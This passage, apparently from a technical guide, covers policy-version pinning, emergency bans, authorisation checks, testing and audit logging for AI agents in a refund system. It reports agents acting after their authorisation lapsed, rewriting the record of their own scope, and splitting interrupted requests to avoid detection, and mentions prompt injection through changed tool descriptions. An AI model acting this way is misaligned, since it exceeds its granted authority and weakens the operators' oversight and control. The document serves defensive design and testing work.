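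Merging the calls helped more than rewriting the request, and the refund system can use the same approach. Its drafting tool checks the amount and saves the draft in one transaction, so no change can happen between the check and the save. A transaction can't cover the hours until payment because an approver has to act in between. The pin keeps the policy version fixed during that time.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, found only two papers on this fault in agents. One was *Mind the Gap*, and the other found the fault in ten open-source browser agents. Both are about changes to data, such as messages and web pages, rather than changes to a written policy.

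### Fixed terms, current facts

Pinning protects only the terms. Facts such as the parcel's arrival or another refund on the order still have to be current. The software therefore decides on an action $a$ by

$$d = D(a,\; P_{\text{pinned}},\; S_{\text{now}})$$

where $P_{\text{pinned}}$ is the operating policy in the run record and $S_{\text{now}}$ is the current state: the order, the courier's record, Ana's rights and any emergency ban.

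Bhadane and colleagues give an example of a fact that changes after an approval. An insurer's agent, which may approve claims below 5,000 dollars, approves one for 4,800. Before the payment, a revised estimate raises the loss to 7,200 dollars, which needs senior approval. Their system stores every input behind an approval and withdraws permission to proceed if a relevant input changes, even if it later changes back.

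They tested this by replaying 42 scripted cases, including 15 in which an approval became invalid after it was given. A comparison system that never rechecked approvals acted on all 15. The proposed system held 14 and had to reverse one payment or similar effect that was already in progress when the facts changed. The proposed system sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 for the other system. No live agent took part, and the researchers wrote both the cases and the rules. They acknowledge that a simple recheck just before the action could catch many of the same changes.

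Rechecking after every change would waste work. In five more cases, Bhadane and colleagues added 10 to 20 irrelevant events to each. A system that reacted to any change made 74 new decisions, while one that tracked only relevant inputs made none. In the refund system, a customer's new phone number shouldn't reopen a draft, but a second refund on the order should. The selective approach fails if a designer forgets to list a relevant input.

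Bhadane and colleagues also treat a new policy version as a relevant change, which conflicts with pinning. Other designs conflict with it too. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) allows an earlier permission to be reused only if the policy version is exactly the same. He and Yu describe two standards. Under the strict one, an action goes ahead only if everything the agent relied on, including the policy, is unchanged. Under the looser one, an action based on older inputs can go ahead if it also satisfies the current policy. Either standard would block the 150-euro payment after version 8 replaced version 7.

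Those rules suit a policy that must take effect immediately, such as a ban on paying a fraudulent account. But a tenant can reasonably let a refund case finish on the terms it started with, so that version 7 still applies to that run while new runs use version 8. A matching hash proves only that version 7 is unaltered. He and Yu point out that a supplier's certificate keeps the same text and hash after its issuer revokes it. The tenant's own rules therefore have to determine whether version 7 still applies and what happens if the tenant withdraws it.

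The prototype by He and Yu blocked every fault they introduced in 28 test sequences and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each database commit. Such checks therefore need not be slow, at least in a prototype.

### Three systems that record versions

GitLab, which makes software for storing and building code, has the most developed agent versioning among these examples. According to GitLab's *AI Catalog*, nobody can change a saved version of a custom agent or flow (a workflow of several steps). When a team turns on an agent that another project manages, GitLab keeps the team on a fixed version until someone with sufficient rights chooses to update.

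The pin belongs to a project or group, so a system that needs one version per run would have to copy the pinned version into each run's record. The project that manages an agent normally has no pin and always uses the latest version. Changing an agent's name or description doesn't create a new version, but in the refund system, anything the agent reads should be part of the version, including the policy's title.

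Pinning can also easily fail in one part of a product while working in others, as it did at GitLab. GitLab's *Meta*, a page that tracked every feature required to use the pinned version, listed chat with custom agents as unfinished in December 2025, under "Core aspects for security". Automatic triggers already used the pinned version, so the same agent could have run under different versions depending on whether a chat or a trigger started it. Several pages for viewing and editing agents had the same fault, so a reviewer could have inspected a version other than the one in use. A later tracking page, GitLab's *AI agent and flow versioning*, marks the chat and most of these pages as fixed. Two entries remained open because the pinned version appeared where the latest should have.

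A designer can avoid this by having every component load policies through one function, such as `load_pinned`, and blocking any other access to the store. The run record should also hold the full version number, because a prefix such as "1" could match both 1.0.0 and 1.1.0. GitLab's *AI Catalog Backend Architecture*, for example, names its database field "pinned_version_prefix".

Open Policy Agent is a general-purpose program that evaluates access rules for other software. It loads rules in packages called bundles. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* explains that a bundle can carry a revision label, such as the identifier of a saved change in a code repository. An operator can also require a signature that covers the hash of each file in the bundle. If the signature check fails, the program keeps its existing bundle.

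When Open Policy Agent hashes structured files, it ignores spacing and field order. This makes sense for rules that a program reads, but the hash of policy text that a model reads should cover the exact characters, because a change in layout might affect how the model interprets a clause.

A new bundle takes effect immediately for every caller, which is the "latest" behaviour that caused the problem in the example. Servers also fetch bundles at intervals, so two of them can briefly enforce different revisions. To pin a run, the designer could put the checks for versions 7 and 8 in the same bundle under separate names, and have the drafting tool request the version listed in the run record. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes entries that contain the request, the result and the bundle's revision at the time. An entry is enough to show which rules applied, but it may be missing, because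 operators can filter entries out and the program drops some if they exceed a configured rate.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) ties the policy version to each action. Software outside the agent converts a proposed action into a standard form, then permits it, refuses it or defers it to a person. The tool accepts only actions that come with a signed permission. Each decision produces a record containing a sequence number, a hash of the action, the policy version, a hash of the relevant state, the decision, the time and a hash of the previous record, so deleting or editing an entry breaks the chain. The record identifies the policy only by a version label, such as "policies:v12", so it is reliable only if nobody alters version 12. A hash of the policy's content would let a reviewer check whether it had changed.

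In Fatmi's tests, none of 50,000 attempts to use a permission from an outdated policy version succeeded. Half of all decisions took 2.24 milliseconds or less. The developer ran these tests on a single computer. Fatmi defines coverage as the share of attempts that did not execute without a valid permission, and reports 99.93% in normal operation. Taken literally, this figure means that 7 in 10,000 attempts executed without a valid permission, but the paper's list of bypass attempts shows none succeeding. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults in the test setup.

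Faramesh would reject the permission for the 150-euro draft once version 8 became active. To support pinned runs, it would have to check the permission against the version in the run record instead of the active version.

| System | What has a version | How long a version applies |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | An agent or flow | Until the project or group updates its pin |
| Open Policy Agent | A bundle of rules | Until the next bundle loads |
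| Faramesh | A set of policies | For one decision |
| Refund system | Policy text with its checks | For one run |

### Models and tools also change

An agent can behave differently on Tuesday than on Monday although the refund policy hasn't changed. Its provider may have updated the model, or a developer may have reworded its standing instructions. The run record should therefore identify these parts too:

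```json
"agent": {
  "instructions": { "version": 12, "sha256": "c94e...07" },
  "model": "exact version name from the provider",
  "tools": { "version": 5, "sha256": "18d2...ba" },
  "rule_engine": "exact release number"
}
```

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that every change to an agent's prompts or tools should create a new registered version with a new hash and retire the old one. The operator should keep the old version available until every run pinned to it has ended. The operator can't always do this for a model, because the provider may withdraw it. If that happens during a run, the safest course is to stop the run and give the case to a clerk instead of silently switching models.

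Tools from outside suppliers are harder to pin. Many agents connect to them through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for describing tools to a model. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that the protocol has no version pinning for tool descriptions, so a server that passed an audit can behave differently later. According to *MCP-38* (2026), current client programs don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. A changed description could carry a prompt injection. The refund system can keep an approved copy of each description and block a run from starting if the supplier's version has a different hash. This won't detect a change to the code behind an unchanged description. For a tool that handles money or private letters, the operator should run a fixed copy of the code.

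The policy engine, the program that evaluates the checks, also needs a fixed version. HashiCorp added this option to Terraform Cloud, its infrastructure management service, after engine updates broke customers' policies. The policies hadn't changed, but the new engine versions interpreted the policy language differently or rejected it. Terraform Cloud still uses the latest version unless a customer selects another.

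An old policy can even remain in the model itself if the model was trained on it. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) studies models that learn a policy in training so that they don't need the full text in every request. In one of its tests, the model is told that parts of the policy it learned have changed. If a tenant trained its agent on version 7 in this way, a run pinned to version 8 would still use a model that had learned the 200-euro limit. The drafting tool would block an excessive amount, but the reply to the customer might still promise it. Keeping the text out of training is simpler for a policy that changes often.

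### What nobody has measured

No published experiment appears to compare agents that read a pinned policy with agents that read the latest one. Existing research tests whether a model can adapt to a policy change. *PolicyBank* (2026) found existing benchmarks inadequate for testing policy updates and extended τ-bench to test them. Pinning instead keeps a policy change from affecting a run in progress.

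The argument for pinning is therefore based on how the software works. If every component uses `load_pinned`, the agent and the checks can't use different versions, and ordinary software tests can confirm this without a model. It is unknown whether agents also make fewer mistakes. Pinning can't correct a badly written policy, so every run that starts under that version will have the same error. It also doesn't make an agent obey the policy. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, agents failed many tasks with a single, unchanging policy in their instructions.

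The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take an existing customer service benchmark, publish a new policy version partway through each task, and give half the agents pinned reads. They could count replies that quote the wrong limit, drafts the tool refuses, and tasks the agent never finishes. The test should include runs with no policy change, to check whether the two groups otherwise perform equally well.

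## Changing or withdrawing a policy while runs are in progress

A pinned run is unaffected by later edits to the policy, including edits that correct mistakes. Suppose an editor typed "at least one day late" in version 7 of the refund policy instead of "at least five days late", and the second editor missed it. The text and the check contain the same error, so the drafting tool accepts refunds for customers the tenant owes nothing. A corrected version 8 applies only to runs that start after it takes effect, so runs pinned to version 7 keep drafting undeserved refunds until somebody intervenes.

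Removing the pins would again allow a run to read one limit and then be held to a different one. A better design pins only what needs to stay the same during a run and checks everything else when the agent acts.

### What to pin and what to check afresh

A run can keep the operating policy it started with because that version was valid at the time. Access rights still need to be checked at every request, as Ana's do under delegation.

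| Item | Which version applies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund terms and their checks | Pinned | The agent, the tool and the approver need the same limit |
| Rights of Ana, the approver and the agent | Current | The tenant may have withdrawn them |
| Order and courier records | Current | The parcel may have arrived |
| Emergency bans | Current | They exist to stop runs already in progress |

Checking current rights should only reduce what a run can do. If an administrator adds permissions to the case agent's role at noon, a run that started at 11:00 keeps the shorter list of permissions in its token.

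Some business rules should also follow the latest version. *Versioning process definitions*, by the workflow engine maker Camunda, describes an order process in which billing follows the rules in force when the order arrived, because the customer accepted the offer on those terms. Shipping follows the latest rules, since finding the goods can take a long time. Similarly, in the refund system, the amount should follow the earlier rules, and the return address for a broken kettle should follow the latest ones.

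*Zanzibar*, a paper by Pang, Cáceres and colleagues on the system that stores permissions for Google services such as Drive and YouTube, describes the harm that old access rights can do, which it calls the "new enemy" problem. In one example, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new contents. If the server checks a copy of the list from before the removal, Bob can read what Charlie wrote. The same could happen if the tenant took Ana off case 3117 because the customer is her neighbour, and the customer then sent in a medical letter. A server using the old list would give that letter to Ana's run.

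Zanzibar doesn't use the newest list for every check, because that would require slow communication between distant data centres. Instead, Google's services store a timestamp with each version of a document, and any later check must satisfy

$$T_{\text{access list}} \ge T_{\text{content}}$$

Bob therefore can't see anything added after his removal, although he may briefly still see what was there before. Requests to change a document are checked against the latest list. A refund system with copies in several regions could likewise allow reads based on slightly outdated rights but check payments against the latest ones. If it has only one database, it can check the latest rights every time.

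### The combined rule

The server should allow an action $a$ only if it passes three tests:

$$\text{allowed}(a) \iff a \in P_{\text{pinned}} \;\text{ and }\; a \in E_{\text{now}} \;\text{ and }\; a \notin B_{\text{now}}$$

- $P_{\text{pinned}}$ is what the run's pinned operating policy allows, given the current facts of the case.
- $E_{\text{now}}$ is what the current rights of whoever is acting allow. For a draft, this is the run's effective permission. For a payment, it is the approver's.
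- $B_{\text{now}}$ is everything that a current emergency ban forbids.

Suppose the tenant bans refunds above 100 euros while case 3117 is open under version 7, which allows refunds of up to 200 euros. A 150-euro draft passes the first two tests and fails the third. A 250-euro draft would fail the first test even without the ban.

An emergency ban applies to every run, whatever version its record names. *Policies*, by StepSecurity, a company that protects automated software builds on GitHub, describes a similar mechanism. When StepSecurity's staff confirm that an attacker has compromised a shared component, they add it to a list, and the software cancels new runs that use it. After the component's owner cleans it up, the ban covers only the compromised versions. Each check also saves a copy of the list, so a reviewer can tell later why a run went ahead. The refund system needs the same record,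 but its bans must also apply to runs that are already open.

A ban can only narrow what is allowed. If $X$ is the set of actions that pass the first two tests, then

$$B_{\text{old}} \subseteq B_{\text{new}} \;\Rightarrow\; X \setminus B_{\text{new}} \subseteq X \setminus B_{\text{old}}$$

The tenant can let one person impose a ban quickly, since the worst result is a delay to legitimate refunds. Lifting a ban restores permissions, so it should require two people.

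For the same reason, a ban can't create a duty. Suppose a new law, effective today, entitles every customer whose parcel is three days late to 50 euros. A correct version 7 refuses refunds for parcels less than five days late, and no ban can make it allow one. Banning refunds below 50 euros would stop the agent from offering 20, but the customer would then get nothing, which also breaks the law. The tenant has to move the open runs to a version that contains the new duty, or stop them and have clerks pay.

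### Checking at the moment of payment

The server must apply the rule when it saves a draft and again when an approver releases it, because a ban may arrive in the hours between. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of an action that waits for a reviewer while another uses up the team's remaining budget. The first action was acceptable when it joined the queue, but a new check after the review refuses it. The final check and the payment instruction belong in one transaction, as do the check and save of a draft. Otherwise, as *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) points out, a change could occur between the check and the instruction.

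Agents can't be relied on to notice a withdrawal on their own. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, told five models the authorisation rule and then changed a relevant fact during the task. Without a notice, all five usually finished the task with an unauthorised result, even when they had a tool that could have revealed the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all such results for the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer for Qwen and Gemma.

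In a separate test on coding tasks, the same three stronger models tried to publish software after their approval had lapsed without notice. A service that checked only whether the software was unchanged accepted all 12 attempts. One that also checked the approval accepted none, and the extra check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds. In 11 of the 12 refused cases, the agents then published to a test site that their instructions named as a fallback. The case agent should likewise have a permitted next step after a refusal, such as passing the case to a clerk.

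### Finish, move or stop

The tenant can treat open runs in three ways when a policy changes. The workflow engines from Camunda and Temporal support all three. They attach versions to the program or diagram that controls the steps, rather than to a written policy, but the choices are much the same.

Open runs can **finish on the old version**. Camunda does this by default and notes that companies often have legal reasons for it. Temporal's *Worker Versioning* offers it as an option for each type of workflow and recommends it for jobs that take minutes, such as processing an order. Temporal's *Sunset and garbage collection* calls an old version "draining" while it has open runs and "drained" once the last one closes. This approach suits an ordinary change of terms, such as a lower limit for future customers.

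An operator can **move a run to a new version at a checkpoint**, a point where no step is half done. Camunda's *Process instance migration* requires the run to be waiting for something, such as a person's decision. The operator maps each active step to a step in the new version, and the engine moves either all of them or none. Camunda recommends moving runs to fix a bug or to apply a time-sensitive legal rule, but warns that a bad mapping can leave a run stuck.

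When Camunda moves a running workflow to a new version, it keeps the existing values. A refund system that did the same would carry a 150-euro refund draft made under version 7 into version 8. The system should instead delete the draft, clear the agent's conversation and have the agent redo its work under version 8.

An approver's decision must not carry over to the new version either. Suppose one person approved the old draft of the refund, and another approved the new draft but then withdrew that approval. If the server checks separately whether any approval is live and whether any approval is for the current version, both checks pass, even though no live approval covers the refund under version 8. Santos-Grueiro calls this fault evidence pooling, and the remedy is to require a single approval that meets every condition.

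Temporal's *Upgrade on Continue-as-New* lets a workflow move to a new version without changing a run halfway. The workflow ends its current run at a suitable point and starts another on the new version with the data it needs. Temporal recommends this for AI agents that run for weeks, although the feature is still experimental. A sleeping workflow can't switch to the new version until something wakes it, so a refund run waiting a month for a document would stay on the old version during that time unless the operator sent it a signal.

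**Stop.** The system cancels the run, then either gives the case to a clerk or restarts it under an approved version. To make this reliable, the policy store should record whether each version is still approved, and `load_pinned` should refuse to load withdrawn versions. NHI Management Group's *Who is accountable when a pinned agent version still allows old behavior?* also advises treating "pinned" and "approved" as separate states.

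The tenant should first stop new runs from starting on the faulty version, whichever treatment it picks. Temporal's *Recover pinned Workflows after a bad rollout* puts this step first and warns that it doesn't affect runs already pinned to that version. The search index lags, so a search for those runs may miss some, and the operator has to repeat it until the version has drained.

Runs that have closed need more care. Operators should run Temporal's restart command only once per batch, because repeating it cancels the earlier restarts and begins new ones. In a refund department, restarting a closed case could pay the customer twice, so a clerk should review each closed case and decide whether to ask for any money back.

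### A faulty version with 120 open runs

Suppose the tenant discovers the "one day late" error when 120 runs are open under version 7, each with one refund that no approver has released. Version 8 corrects the error and lowers the limit from 200 to 100 euros. In the worst case, every claim is for the maximum and the tenant owes none of the refunds.

| Treatment | Most the tenant can still wrongly pay, in euros | Extra work |
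|---|---|---|
| All runs finish under version 7 | 24,000 | None |
| All finish, with a ban on refunds above 100 euros | 12,000 | New drafts for larger claims |
| All move to version 8 before release | 0 from this error | 10 hours of agent time |
| All stop | 0, apart from refunds already released | 30 hours of clerks' time |

The work estimates assume five minutes per case for the agent and 15 for a clerk. Approvers also have to review every new draft.

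The amounts depend on how quickly the treatment takes effect. If approvers release $r$ of the 120 refunds first, and each later one can cost at most $c$ euros, the exposure is

$$200r + c(120 - r)$$

An approver who takes three minutes per draft releases five refunds in 15 minutes. A 15-minute delay therefore leaves 1,000 euros at risk under a full stop, instead of nothing, and 12,500 euros under the 100-euro ban, instead of 12,000.

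The ban on large refunds reduces each wrong payment without preventing any, and it also cuts refunds for customers whose parcels really were five days late. A ban on refunds for parcels less than five days late, checked against the courier's record, would stop every wrong payment and allow the correct ones, but nobody can write it until they understand the fault. The tenant could ban all releases for the first half hour, switch to the narrower ban once an editor finds the error, and then decide whether the remaining runs should finish or move.

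If version 7's only fault were that its limit should have been 100 euros, the 100-euro ban would remove all the excess. The remaining 12,000 euros would be refunds that version 8 also allows.

### Who may move a pin

Anyone who can move a pin can choose the terms for a case, so the agent must not have that right, just as it has no say in the original pin.

The Update Framework's *Security* lists two attacks on software update systems that apply here. In a rollback attack, an attacker supplies files older than those a computer has already received, so that it installs software with known weaknesses. In an indefinite freeze attack, the attacker keeps supplying files the computer has already received, so that it never detects new ones.

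Moving a run from version 8 back to version 7 would be a rollback. Giving the payment service yesterday's ban list would be a freeze, and checking the list's signature wouldn't detect this, because the list was genuine yesterday. Under The Update Framework's principles, a system never accepts files older than those it has already seen, and trust expires unless someone renews it. The ban list should therefore have a version number that increases with each update, and it should expire after perhaps five minutes. If the payment service can't get a fresh list, it should stop paying. An outage would then delay refunds, but customers already wait hours for an approver.

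People sometimes need to restore an old version. AWS's *Versioning IAM policies*, which concerns access rules, gives the example of an administrator whose new version accidentally locks users out. The administrator makes the previous version the default, and it takes effect for every user, group and role with that policy. Someone who misused this right could restore permissions the company had deliberately removed. In the refund system, an editor who wants the old terms back should publish them again as version 9, with the usual review. Version numbers then always rise, so the software can treat any move to a lower number as an attack.

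AWS also warns that blocking changes to the default version requires denying two operations, because permission to create a version includes permission to make it the default. The case agent could have similar indirect ways to switch versions. For example, if it could cancel its run and start another, the new run might be pinned to a different version. The designer has to remove every such route, including write access to the run record.

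Moving a pin could require two policy editors, one to propose the move and the other to approve it. A move should normally cover every run that meets a stated condition, such as "all open runs on version 7", because an editor who can move a single run can use that power to favour a friend. The run record should keep the old version, the new version, both editors' names and the reason for the move.

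### When pins expire

A refund run normally ends within a day, but some wait weeks for a courier's report. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses the term "authorization decay" for authority that becomes outdated as work goes on, so a call that is valid at the first step may be invalid at the fiftieth. Token expiry doesn't solve this for policies, because a run that resumes with a new token stays pinned to its old policy.

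The tenant could set each pin to expire after seven days. The run would then pause until a policy editor either renews the old version or moves the run to the current one. If version 7 stops taking new runs on 1 March, then by 8 March an editor will have approved a renewal for every run still using it. Much shorter periods would cause consent fatigue among the editors. The payment service should check the expiry date itself, since a sleeping run can't.

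Expiry also helps the operator retire old versions. Temporal's *Roll out and pin Workflows* notes that long pinned runs keep a version from draining, and moving them to another fixed version only postpones the problem. Camunda suggests splitting any process that lasts longer than about six months at a point where nothing happens. In its example, a phone company ends the first process when it ships the phone, keeps a reminder, and starts a new process when the contract comes up for renewal 24 months later. A tenant that checks on a repaired kettle after a year could do the same, and the second run would get the policy in force when it starts.

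A renewal is sometimes the fairest choice. If a clerk has already promised a customer 150 euros in writing under version 7, moving the run to version 8 would break that promise.

### Delays in withdrawing rights

A withdrawal takes effect only when the enforcement point learns of it. If an agent makes $v$ requests per second and the server relies on a saved answer for $d$ seconds, up to

$$N = v \cdot d$$

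requests can go through after the tenant has withdrawn the right. At one request per second and a delay of five minutes, that is 300. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cites an analysis by Parakhin that found the same relationship and proposed limiting a saved answer by number of uses instead of time. If an answer is good for ten requests, a fast agent gets no more out of it than a slow one. For payments, the refund system should save no answers at all.

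Queues also delay the effect of a withdrawal, because a payment instruction may still be waiting in one after someone has withdrawn the permission it relies on. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a counter, called an authority epoch, that goes up when the agent's effective authority changes. Each instruction carries the counter's value from when the system authorised it. If an instruction carries 41 and the counter is now at 42, the payment service rejects it and the workflow has to request authorisation again. One counter for the whole tenant would cancel every waiting payment whenever anyone changed jobs, so the refund system should keep a separate counter for each run.

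Withdrawal also can't undo what has already happened. *Nexus* (2026), which describes software for running agents across several devices, tested withdrawing a right while a read was queued. The read finished under its earlier authorisation, but the server applied the current rights to the write that followed. In case 3117, the tenant can delete a waiting draft and may be able to recall a payment that the bank hasn't processed, but it can't make the agent's conversation private again once a letter has gone to the wrong run.

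Stopping a run can cause a further problem if the agent treats the interruption as a fault. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that after a timeout, an agent may change the details of a request, split it in two or switch tools, so the software no longer recognises it as a repeat. For example, an agent might replace one interrupted refund draft for 90 euros with two for 45 each. The system should therefore count refunds by order rather than by request, and stopping a run should cancel its token so that the agent can't try again.

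## Testing the design and auditing the runs

A reviewer should first test the access limits without the agent, by sending requests straight to the server. If a model takes part, the test may pass only because the model never sent a forbidden request, and the next model might send one.

### The refusal table

The *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, recommends making an authorization matrix that lists every feature and the roles that may use it. The matrix can have a third dimension for data, which in the refund system is the tenant. The record in a request can belong to the requester's own tenant, to another tenant or, if its tenant number is missing, to none. Five roles, 12 actions and three tenant relations give 180 cells, or 15 per action.

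| Action | Who succeeds in their own tenant | Cells that must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Read a case | Case handler, approver, case agent | 12 |
| Read the current refund policy | Policy editor, case handler, approver, case agent | 11 |
| Read an unpublished policy version | Policy editor | 14 |
| Publish a policy version | Policy editor | 14 |
| Propose moving a run to another version | Policy editor | 14 |
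| Draft a refund | Case handler, case agent | 13 |
| Release a refund | Approver | 14 |
| Write a case note | Case handler | 14 |
| Change a customer's address | Case handler | 14 |
| Close a case | Case handler | 14 |
| Export cases | Case handler | 14 |
| Give a user a role | Tenant administrator | 14 |

Access should succeed in only 18 cells and be refused in 162, including all 120 for records that belong to another tenant or to none. The expected results have to come from the design. If a developer copies them from what the server does now, any existing mistake becomes an expected result. A scanning tool can't supply them either. AppSec Labs' *Authorization Testing* points out that such a tool has no way to determine which role should reach which function.

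The test needs two invented tenants and an account for each human role. The authorisation server issues the case agent a real token for one test case. A program then sends the 180 requests and compares each response with the table.

OWASP's sample program checks only the status code, 200 for success and 403 for refusal. That isn't enough here, because a server can return a refusal and still make the change. AppSec Labs gives the example of a server that redirected to a login page but carried out the action anyway. The test should therefore check the database for a new draft or payment. If the database silently filters rows, a request for another tenant's case may return an empty list with code 200, which the test should count as a refusal.

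Each of the 18 successes also needs a test with a slightly different request that the server must refuse. The agent may read case 3117 but not 3171, and under version 8 it may draft a refund of 100 euros but not 101. An approver may release a refund, but not one they ordered. The successes need testing too, because a server that refused everything would pass the other 162 cells.

OWASP recommends repeating the test at every release, because most authorization faults appear when developers add or change a feature without checking how the change affects access.

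### What trials with a live agent add

Trials with a live agent can show whether it finishes its cases with the rights it has, and whether it hands a case to a clerk when it is refused access. They can also reveal ways around the controls that nobody had listed. In the tenant experiment, for example, some agents rewrote the record of their own scope.

They are much weaker evidence that something will never happen. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound $p_u$ is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

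$$(1-p_u)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same bound for early trials of medical treatments. For an operator with 10,000 runs a day across all its tenants, it works out as follows:

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 582 |
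| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be zero, but 300 clean trials can't rule out a rate as high as about 100 failures a day. Lowering that upper limit to one failure a day would take 2,500 hours of agent time at five minutes per run.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that clean results are useful if testers state what they establish. The choice of test matters more than the number of trials. In Kaur's example, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against a badly designed system and 10% of the time against a good one. One failed attack is then as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. An attack that succeeds equally often against both systems doesn't help distinguish them. A reviewer should therefore plant instructions where the design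 might be weak instead of running thousands more ordinary complaints.

The bound also assumes that trials are independent, and 300 rewordings of ten complaints are closer to ten independent trials than to 300. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that AI developers' published zeros are based on different units. One covers repeated attempts at a single task and another covers tasks with up to 30 attempts each, so neither can be put directly into the formula. Real fraudsters also change their letters after seeing what fails, so past trials may not represent future complaints. The count has to restart whenever the model or its instructions change.

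*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, says that anyone who reads "zero events" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Testers should take the count from the server's log, because an agent could open case 3171 and not mention it in its reply.

Testers may be tempted to stop as soon as the results look good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a bound on the probability of a kind of failure not yet seen, which stays valid as testing continues. The simplest version of the bound assumes that test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution.

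### Requests the agent cannot make

Trials can only put an upper bound on the failure rate. But if no tool takes a tenant argument, the agent can't request tenant 17's cases through its tools, however many runs there are. With a limit on amounts, the agent can still request more than the limit, such as 9,000 euros, but the server refuses in the same way every time.

The first guarantee depends on several assumptions. Baig and colleagues assume that an attacker can't forge the token's signature, obtain the database password, run code on the server or alter its source. They also assume that the agent has no other route to the data and can't write to its own scope. They describe their argument as conditional, not as a machine-checked proof. The reviewer can check most of these assumptions directly:

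- From inside the agent's environment, list every tool, agent and network address a run can reach, and try to connect to the database.
- Change the tenant in the token and in the run record, and confirm that both attempts fail.
- Search the agent's files and settings for keys and passwords.
- Read the server code to confirm that every tool passes through the enforcement point.

A route that the reviewer overlooks stays open, which is a good reason to run some live trials as well.

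### What the log must record

An auditor investigating a disputed refund needs to know who did what, under which rules, and whether the software should have allowed it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) shows that one missing field can make such a question unanswerable, however many events the log contains. For example, if the log leaves out the person the agent acted for, nobody can tell whether the person who approved a refund had also asked the agent for it.

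The entry for the 150-euro draft on case 3117 could look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "09:03:12",
  "run": "R-5821",
  "agent": "case-agent",
  "person": "ana",
  "role": "Case agent",
  "scope": ["read case 3117", "total earlier refunds",
            "read run policies", "translate letter",
            "draft one refund on case 3117"],
  "tenant": 12,
  "record": "case 3117",
  "action": { "name": "draft_refund", "amount": 150 },
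  "policy": { "name": "refund", "version": 7,
              "sha256": "5f1c...e2" },
  "facts": { "price_paid": 180, "refunded_total": 0,
             "days_late": 6, "drafts_in_run": 0 },
  "ban_list": 31,
  "result": "allowed"
}
```

Recording the facts and the ban list's version lets an auditor repeat the decision. Fatmi stores a hash instead, which an auditor can use to check facts that someone else has kept, but not to recover them.

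Refusals need the same fields plus a machine-readable reason code, as Agent Policy's draft standard *Policy Decision* requires. If the agent tried 250 euros, was refused and then drafted 200, a log of successes would show only an ordinary draft. The log should also record both what an agent requested and what it received. In an example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), one agent asks for a second agent to be given a refund tool and the right to pay up to 5,000. The software grants neither, because the first agent has no payment right to pass on.

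When the case agent calls the translation agent, the log entry has to name both. When one agent takes on another's role, AWS suggests including the first agent's identifier in the session name. Even good logging software can miss this link. In tests cited by Nian and colleagues, Aegis, a program that checks and records tool calls before they run, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, but its records don't show the full chain of who asked whom.

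Someone who can edit the log can hide a bad decision. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, a log that only accepts additions, entries linked by hashes, and signed entries. Signatures let an outsider check the record without trusting the operator, which matters in a dispute between the operator and a tenant.

Sources disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log it, including rejected plans, while *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) deliberately leaves it out. An auditor doesn't need it to check an access decision, because the server doesn't use it to make that decision. It can help explain a strange proposal, but it may also contain a customer's private details. The operator can store it separately, restrict access more tightly and delete it sooner. If someone deletes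 it, the log should record the deletion, because *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises distinguishing withheld evidence from evidence the system never captured.

### Replaying one refund

To replay the 150-euro decision, an auditor does the following:

1. Check the log's signatures, and confirm that the stored version 7 still matches the recorded hash.
2. Confirm that the scope includes drafting a refund on case 3117, and compare it with the history of Ana's rights and the agent's role.
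3. Run version 7's check on the recorded facts, using the rule engine's recorded release. The amount is below the 200-euro limit and the price paid, the parcel was six days late, and the run had no earlier draft.
4. Confirm that ban list 31 didn't forbid the refund.
5. Compare the result with the log.

The original decision and the replayed decision are both "allowed". If they differed, the auditor would suspect a missing fact, a changed rule engine or an altered record. Running the same facts under version 8 gives a refusal, so the policy version explains why another customer got less. These checks don't show that the facts were true, because the replay would repeat an error such as a wrong date recorded by the courier.

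The model's choice of 150 euros is harder to repeat. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that hosted models can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. This happens because the order of rounding in the arithmetic can change with the number of requests a server handles together. Shah's software therefore reports how often a replay matches the original actions, and Shah doesn't claim that the actions are reproducible. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed did replay exactly.

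The usual solution is to save the model's output. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that replays a run from the recorded outputs of the model and tools. This reconstructs what happened but can't show whether the model would do the same thing again.

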